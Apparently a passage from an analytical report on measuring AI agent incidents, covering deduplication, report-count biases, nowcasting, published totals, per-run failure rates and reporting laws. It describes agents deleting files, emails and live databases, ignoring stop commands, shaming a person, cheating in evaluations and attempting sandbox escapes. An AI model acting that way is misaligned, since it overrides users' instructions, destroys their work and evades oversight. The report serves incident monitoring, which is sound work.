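Splitting this group was right because it contained six separate failures, each of which lost a different person's files. The study would otherwise have counted them as one incident. News readers make the same mistake if they dismiss a second story about Claude deleting files as a repeat without checking what it deleted.

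The reviewers cited the long time span as a reason for splitting both groups, but it was a good guide only for the Claude posts. The details were a good guide for both groups, since the Claude posts described six different losses and the Replit posts kept returning to the same database and codebase. When the date of the action is missing, a matching victim or unusual detail is therefore a better guide than the gap between publication dates.

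The six deletions came to light because their group was large enough for the researchers to review. They did not review groups of only two posts, so two separate deletions could have been left counted as one incident. Outside the larger groups listed in the appendix, merging removed 45 posts from the count, so wrong merges there could have left out at most 45 incidents.

Some pairs will still be uncertain. A reader can count each of these as "one or two" incidents and give the total as a range. For the Replit posts, the range is zero to two new incidents.

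### What the number of reports does and doesn't measure

One incident accounted for 112 of the 895 credible reports, or one in eight. An agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source framework, deleted or archived hundreds of emails from the inbox of a user named Summer Yue. It ignored several commands to stop and later admitted violating her instructions. The posts about it appeared within 17 days. The researchers correctly counted them as one incident, so they made up 111 of the 197 duplicates found.

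The other 783 reports described 697 incidents. Of the 698 incidents in total, at least 644 rest on a single post. The study removed far more duplicate reports of one viral story than of all the other incidents combined.

The number of posts had little to do with how serious an incident was:

| Incident | Posts | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Summer Yue's inbox | 112 | An agent deleted or archived hundreds of emails |
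| The rejected code | 6 | An agent published a post shaming the person who had turned it down |
| A live system destroyed by Claude | 8 | Claude deleted servers and a database with 2.5 years of student submissions |

The rejected code scored 8 out of 9, higher than any other incident in the study. The score reflects the strength of the evidence as well as the behaviour, so it doesn't measure harm alone. But the other case, in which Claude deleted a company's live system, also seems worse than the damaged inbox, and it had only a fourteenth as many posts. The 13-hour outage at Amazon's cloud division isn't on the study's list of viral incidents.

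These numbers also don't measure coverage very well. The 112 posts exclude news articles, posts on other sites, and posts on X without an image or a chat link. Posts that only commented on the story would mostly have scored too low to be included, so the number of people who wrote about the inbox must be much higher. The AI Incident Database has a similar limit, since the three reports listed under the Utah crash are only the ones that contributors filed.

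Many reports of the same incident can still be useful, because different people may add details that help to date it or identify the victim. A single post gives a reader less to check. For example, only one of the study's posts mentions the user whose Downloads folder Claude deleted in March, so a reader who wanted to confirm the loss would probably have to ask that user.

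## Estimating how often such failures happen

Suppose an agent like Larkfield's wrongly deletes invoices once in every 1,000 runs. A company that runs it ten times a month can expect one such failure in about eight years, while a company that runs it 5,000 times a month can expect five a month, even though the agent is equally reliable at both. It's impossible to calculate how often agents fail from a list of incidents alone, even one with no duplicates, because the list leaves out the runs in which nothing went wrong. Most readers don't have such a list, only a rough sense of how many headlines they have seen.

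### From failures to headlines

The number of reports depends on six quantities:

reports = exposure × failure rate × share detected × share disclosed × share covered × reports per covered incident

Exposure is the amount of agent activity in which a failure could have occurred, such as the number of runs. The failure rate is the share of those runs in which an agent oversteps its limits. For a failure to reach the news, someone has to notice it, someone who knows about it has to make it public, and a news outlet has to cover it. The last quantity is the average number of reports per covered incident.

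The table compares two invented years that differ in only two ways. In the busy year, companies disclose twice the share of the failures they detect, and outlets publish twice as many reports about each incident they cover.

| Step | Quiet year | What is left | Busy year | What is left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 1,000,000 runs | 1,000,000 runs | 1,000,000 runs | 1,000,000 runs |
| Failure rate | 1 in 10,000 | 100 failures | 1 in 10,000 | 100 failures |
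| Share detected | 0.3 | 30 | 0.3 | 30 |
| Share disclosed | 0.4 | 12 | 0.8 | 24 |
| Share covered | 0.5 | 6 | 0.5 | 12 |
| Reports per covered incident | 10 | 60 reports | 20 | 240 reports |

Readers see four times as many reports in the busy year, although agents failed 100 times in both.

The number of news reports can also stay the same when the failure rate changes. If the rate tripled to 300 failures but companies detected only a tenth of them, they would know about 30. With the quiet year's other figures unchanged, those 30 would again lead to 60 reports. A steady flow of news is therefore weak evidence that agents are behaving as well as before.

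Estimating the number of failures from the number of reports is difficult because the errors multiply. Suppose a reader sees 60 reports and guesses the three shares correctly, but can only be sure that each guess is within a factor of two. The estimate of 100 failures then becomes a range from about 12 to 800.

The formula also treats all failures alike. Someone will almost certainly notice a deleted customer database, but a false figure deep in a long document may never be noticed. The formula therefore works better when applied to one kind of failure at a time.

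### What each step leaves out

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues argue in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (2026) that a raw count of incidents mixes together how widely people use AI systems, how often that use causes harm, and how likely anyone is to observe and report the harm.

Exposure is usually the hardest of these to find out. Mengesha and colleagues write that for most kinds of AI harm, data on use either don't exist or aren't public. Exposure can change the count a lot. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) expected more incidents as more people deployed agents, which would happen even if no agent became less reliable.

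Failures are more likely to be detected when they leave visible damage and when companies look for them. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that people's ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a public list of 44 cases, includes none in which an agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs. METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44. But an agent that did erase the evidence would be much less likely to get on the list, and METR says it can't rule out far more severe incidents that companies missed or kept to themselves.

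Whether a failure is reported depends partly on who saw it. Shaffer Shane and colleagues point out that confidentiality may prevent programmers from posting about failures at work, while less technical users may not realise that anything unusual has happened. Their team has continued to collect incidents from X, and Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports that software developers posted most of the 2026 cases. Incidents of wiped code are therefore likely to be better represented than, for example, wrong entries in a hospital's appointment system.

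Shaffer Shane and colleagues expect that news outlets will then choose to cover incidents that are new, emotional or measurably harmful, especially if someone died. Mengesha and colleagues add that databases built on news have too many sudden, dramatic events reported in English and too few slow or widespread harms. The AI Incident Database contained only a small fraction of the incidents that Shaffer Shane and colleagues found on X.

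Reports per incident vary too much for an average to be very useful. In the X study, 112 posts were about the incident with Summer Yue's inbox, while most incidents had one post.

A single database entry can also represent thousands of events. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for cases in which chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found two entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The 2024 entries described one person each, but the 2025 entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases, because a few of them summarised warnings or statements about large groups of users. The increase from 2024 to 2025 is therefore sixfold if we count entries, but at least 5,000-fold if we count cases.

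Mengesha and colleagues consider trends safer than totals, because a constant bias affects the periods being compared equally. If companies always disclose 40% of the failures they detect, and the other shares also stay constant, then twice as many reports per year means twice as many failures.

In July 2026, Anthropic began searching its old test records, which raised the share of incidents it detected. In September, OpenAI set up regular misalignment reports, which probably raised the share it disclosed. Journalists also became more interested after the Hugging Face hack. Comparing incident counts from that spring and autumn is therefore much less reliable than comparing counts from two months under the same conditions.

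### Why the latest months look too quiet

Because disclosure is slow, a chart of incidents by the month the agent acted will usually show a decline in the most recent months, even if agents are failing as often as before.

Epidemiologists faced this problem in the 1980s, when doctors' reports of AIDS cases often reached health authorities months after diagnosis, so the epidemic seemed to be slowing in the most recent months. They corrected for the delay with a method now often called nowcasting, which uses older cases to estimate what share of reports usually arrives within one month, two months and so on. Dividing each recent count by the share that should have arrived by then estimates the final total.

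Here is how it would work for agent incidents, with invented figures:

| When the agents acted | Incidents public so far | Share usually public by now | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| About four months ago | 12 | 0.75 | 16 |
| About ten weeks ago | 8 | 0.5 | 16 |
| About a month ago | 3 | 0.2 | 15 |

The raw counts fall by three quarters, but the corrected counts barely change. The middle share matches the Agent Incident Ledger, in which half of the incidents were public within 70 days.

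The correction is unreliable when the numbers are small. The estimate would be 10 if two incidents from a month ago had become public instead of three, and 20 if four had.

The shares are also likely to be wrong for agents. A ledger only includes lags for incidents that have already come out, so it misses the slowest ones and makes disclosure look faster than it is. A correction based on those lags will be too small. Epidemiologists can reduce this error by estimating the shares from cases old enough that nearly all the reports have arrived. The ledger's longest lag was 329 days, so doing this for agents would mean going back about a year, when there were fewer incidents and companies handled them differently.

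The lag between an incident and its report must also stay roughly constant, and in 2026 it did not. After the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI and outside experts went through log data from earlier in the year, according to a Reuters story in Insurance Journal (2026). Reuters couldn't establish how many incidents they had found or when those incidents had happened. A search like that turns up many old incidents at once, which makes the usual lag look longer than it may be for new ones.

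A correction for late reports estimates how many incidents will eventually become public. It cannot count incidents that nobody ever discloses, so the estimate may be far lower than the number that happened.

### What the published totals count

Five totals came up repeatedly in 2026, and each counts something different:

| Total | Source | What it counts | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 | METR | Selected cases of agents acting clearly against a user's intention | Up to about June 2026 |
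| 59 | Manifold's Agent Incident Ledger | Incidents in which agents took harmful actions that their operators didn't intend | July 2025 to September 2026 |
| About 30 | TechRadar | Accounts of unauthorised actions from four AI developers | Disclosed July to October 2026 |
| 698 | Shaffer Shane and colleagues | Separate incidents with credible evidence on X | 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 |
| Tens of thousands | Axios | Problematic steps by models, including failed attempts | "Recent months" before 26 September 2026 |

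METR's 44 cases are a selection. Eighteen came from its own tests of models' abilities, where it judged more than 100 solutions to be cheating and kept only the most interesting. An AI agent found another 24 by searching public documents, and companies shared the last two anonymously. METR believes most of the 24 happened in real use, and it left out tests designed to provoke bad behaviour.

Of those 24 public cases, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic's models could account for nearly half the list simply because Anthropic publishes more.

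The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI bot's rogue attack rattles industry leaders, policymakers and consumers* cited METR's 44 cases after the Hugging Face hack but didn't mention how METR had collected them. Many of the cases came from tests, but a reader could easily take the figure as a full count of what agents had done to users.

The ledger's 59 is closer to a list of publicly known incidents, but it too depends on what companies admit.

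TechRadar's contributor gives no source or list for the figure of about 30 incidents, and it can't be traced any further. He adds that about half of them reached an outside party. It would be useful to know how many accidents affected someone else rather than staying inside a test, but readers can't check his estimate.

The count of 698 incidents from X is the best documented of the five. The Loss of Control Observatory succeeded it and produced the count of 1,600 that Mint cited for 2026. Eastern Eye reported that more than 300 of those incidents were from July. The counts of 698 and 1,600 both cover January to mid-March, so adding them would count some incidents twice.

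The July figure also became an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents. *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), which has a summary written by AI, covers a news story about the observatory's total. This one entry therefore represents more than 300 entries in the observatory's collection, some of which could also have their own entries in the OECD's monitor.

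The largest figure comes from unnamed sources, who told Axios that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models took steps that an outside evaluator would consider problematic. The sources thought the total could grow well beyond that. The incidents include failed attempts and tests in which the companies were trying to make a model misbehave. Most are not known to have caused real-world harm.

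Within two hours, Marcus (2026) had called the figure a "toll" in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*. He passed on the caveat that most cases had no known real-world harm, and he reasonably asked about the rest. But a toll normally counts damage, and "has risen" suggests new failures, whereas Axios had reported how many cases people were looking into. The version of Desai's essay in Homeland Security Newswire repeats the number without mentioning the failed attempts or the tests.

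Marcus also contrasted the figure with the "dozens" that OpenAI had mentioned a few days earlier. He was probably referring to the outside organisations that OpenAI had notified. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* (2026) reports that OpenAI first said there were dozens of these and later more than 100. One agent can affect several organisations, and a failed attempt may affect none, so the increase from dozens to tens of thousands comes mostly from counting something different.

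The Axios figure is still useful even though it includes failed escapes. An agent that tries to leave its sandbox and fails has shown what it would do if someone accidentally left the sandbox unsecured, as the testers did in several of the summer's break-ins.

### The rise on X

Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that credible incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month of their study to 319 in the last, which is far too large an increase to be chance. To see whether people were simply talking more about misbehaving AI, they compared this increase with the growth in posts that passed their first screening. Those posts rose 1.7-fold, from 31,159 to about 53,400. Posts that mentioned AI with a negative reaction rose only 1.3-fold.

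If incidents had grown in line with the screened posts, there would have been about 111 in the last month. Growth in posts therefore doesn't explain the other 208. A change in scoring probably doesn't either, because the researchers say they scored the posts using a single model with fixed instructions. This is good evidence that a general increase in posts about AI on X did not produce the rise.

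It doesn't show that agents became more likely to misbehave, as the researchers acknowledge. They list wider use of agents, more capable models and changes in what people report as other possible causes.

The totals imply an average of 2.0 incidents a day in the first month, 3.6 a day in the middle of the study and 10.0 a day in the last month, so most of the increase came late. OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models for agents in February, and OpenClaw, the framework behind the inbox incident, had been available since November. All of these could have contributed to the increase by leading more people to give agents access to their files, by making each agent more likely to take risky actions, or both.

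The missing figure is how much agent use grew between the first month and the last. If the share of failures that people posted about stayed the same, the 4.9-fold rise would mean very different things:

| Growth in agent use | What happened to failures per run |
|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | They roughly tripled |
| 4.9-fold | They stayed the same |
| Tenfold | They fell by about half |

The first row is based on growth in AI spending, one of the few available clues to how fast agent use grew. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, reports that companies' spending on frontier AI more than quadrupled in 2025. If spending grew steadily at fourfold a year, it would grow about 1.6-fold in the 120 days from the start of the study's first month to the start of its last. If agent use had grown no faster than that, the failure rate on X would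 have risen a lot.

But spending is a poor measure of agent use. It covers chatbots as well as agents, leaves out hobbyists running OpenClaw at home, and buys many more runs if prices fall. The number of agent runs may have grown several times faster than spending.

Mengesha and colleagues call a problem "escalating" if both use and harm per use are growing, and "mitigating" if use is growing but harm per use isn't. When the data can't distinguish the two, they recommend calling the trend "unclassifiable". That label fits the rise on X until someone publishes figures on use.

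Changes in how people post are another possible cause. The share of screened posts with credible evidence tripled, from 0.2% to 0.6%. Agents may have been behaving worse, but users may also have learned to attach screenshots of the agent's log to their complaints. Comparing with all screened posts doesn't separate these explanations, because a vague complaint and a well-documented one each count as one post.

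The comparison could also be too strict. Real incidents cause people to post, so more failures may have caused some of the 1.7-fold growth in posts. Treating all of that growth as background chatter would then hide part of the real increase in failures.

Even if wider use explains the whole rise, about five times as many incidents a month means that more people lose files and more work goes into restoring them. The rate per run is more useful to a company deciding whether to use an agent, but the total may be more useful to a regulator or a support team.

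July's near-doubling is harder to interpret. News of the Hugging Face hack broke in the middle of the month and could have prompted people to post about failures they would otherwise have ignored. No one has published a comparison with related posts for July, which would help separate this effect from a real increase.

### Failures per run

A percentage shows how often agents fail only if its denominator is the number of chances to fail. In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, Halamish and Tokarev (2026) reviewed 7,246 publicly reported AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026 for Cyera, a data security company. They found 188 (2.6%) in which an agent did damage with no attacker involved. This is a share of reported incidents, most of which had nothing to do with agents acting alone, so it would fall if reports of fake videos doubled, even if agents kept deleting databases at the same rate.

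The UK's AI Security Institute counted 122 runs, and agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of them (8.2%). With so few runs, the true rate under the same conditions could plausibly be between about 4% and 14%. That range assumes that the runs didn't influence one another, but Scientific American reports that some agents left behind accounts and materials that later agents could reuse, so the uncertainty may be greater.

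The test conditions make 8.2% a poor estimate of the rate in ordinary use. The institute wanted to measure the most the models could do, so it gave them internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safety filters. It had also misconfigured some of the prompts. An accountant's agent would normally run with its filters on and a less aggressive task.

But the conditions don't fully explain the failures, because in some runs the agents went beyond their instructions even though they could have completed the task as intended.

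According to Axios, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model tried to escape from a sandbox in 1.5% of test runs. Anthropic emphasised that these were adversarial experiments in which escaping was the only way to solve the task. The 1.5% can't be compared directly with the institute's 8.2%, because the tasks and the behaviour counted were different.

Tests like these can't easily measure rare failures. If an agent fails once in 10,000 ordinary runs, about 99% of tests with 122 such runs will show no failures. A tester would need about 30,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Testers therefore have good reason to create conditions in which failures are common, but the resulting failure rates don't apply to everyday work.

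Axios suggests that its own large number could reflect a low rate of bad behaviour, because companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, and a small percentage of those can add up to tens of thousands of incidents. The rate depends heavily on how many runs there were. If there were 300,000, then 20,000 incidents would mean one in every 15 runs, but the rate would be about one in 24,000 if there were 481 million, the number of records Anthropic scanned before its September disclosure. Neither figure is a real estimate, because a record may be less than a whole run and the scan covered only one company.

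Rates for ordinary use would be more helpful to most readers, but developers have mainly published individual cases and test results. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say that no one can determine the extent of under-reporting without developers' internal monitoring data.

Even those data would have gaps. TechRadar's contributor points out that a developer can see what its agent said and which tools it called, but only the customer can see what those calls did to the customer's systems. A deletion may look routine in the developer's log until somebody at Larkfield notices that an invoice is missing. Surveys of customers could fill this gap, but the vendor surveys ask whether a company has ever had an incident, and a company that runs more agents is more likely to have had one.

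To estimate a rate, Mengesha and colleagues suggest asking how many harmful events happen in a given period among certain subjects with an opportunity for harm. For Larkfield, the question could be "Among runs in which the agent can delete invoices, how many delete one that the company wanted to keep, per month?" This rules out most published totals, because they don't give the number of runs. It also keeps deleted files and false police tips from being combined in one rate.

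### What mandatory reporting would add

Laws that require companies to report AI incidents are narrow, and most of the reports will not be public. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the AI Office. Providers and users of "high-risk" systems, such as some used in healthcare or infrastructure, must report to national authorities. Shaffer Shane and colleagues give the deadlines as two to 15 days. National Law Review reported in July that the EU had postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, so the reports about general-purpose models matter more for now.

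Mengesha and colleagues note that nobody in the EU has to combine these reports or publish them. They also think the legal definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that most people would call serious.

According to *EU's first AI Act case marks a threshold for AI agents* (Linford, 2026), the EU's AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic its first enforcement requests under the Act in October, over breaches by their agents that summer. The requests could produce details that the companies left out of their own posts, but they concern particular events, so they won't give a failure rate.

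In the United States, California has a reporting law, SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in 2027. Both apply to only a handful of leading developers and cover catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control. Neither requires the reports to be public. The laws are meant for events like the Hugging Face break-in and would almost certainly not cover the photographer's wiped drive in Greece. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues knew of no other jurisdiction that required reports specifically about AI incidents.

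A reporting law raises the share disclosed in the formula. If a law covered every failure in the quiet year and all companies obeyed it, the authorities would hear about 30 failures, where the public had heard about 12. If the authorities published all 30 and each got as much coverage as before, the number of news reports would rise from 60 to 150. The first year of a strict law would look like a crisis, although agents had failed only as often as the year before. If the authorities kept the companies' reports private, news coverage might not change.

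The law would do nothing about the 70 failures that nobody had detected. It could make detection worse, since a company that must report whatever it finds has a reason to look less carefully. A duty to monitor would help. The AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models both require providers to collect and analyse data after release, but Mengesha and colleagues say that neither specifies how to analyse the data.

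An incident report also doesn't say how many times agents ran without failing, so it can't be used to calculate a failure rate. Aviation authorities can calculate accidents per flight because they know roughly how many flights there are. To do the same for agents, a company would have to report the total number of runs alongside the failures, preferably by type of task and by what the agent had permission to do. Developers who object that this would reveal how much business they have could give the figures to a regulator in confidence or publish them as broad ranges.

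Some proposals go further than current laws. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) describes SAFE, a framework from an alliance of more than 120 organisations, including Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike. Participating companies would have to disclose certain agent mishaps and keep detailed records of what went wrong. Better records would help investigators date incidents and match reports, but companies that don't want to disclose could stay out.

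Trout and colleagues want governments to require disclosure of severe AI incidents, much as American securities rules already do for cyberattacks on listed companies. For other incidents, they propose an anonymous, voluntary database at NIST, modelled on NASA's aviation database. Insurers also have an interest in this data, which they need to set prices. Anonymity would encourage companies to report failures and near misses that they now keep quiet about. But reporting would still be voluntary, so the database would be much more useful for learning how agents fail than for estimating how often.
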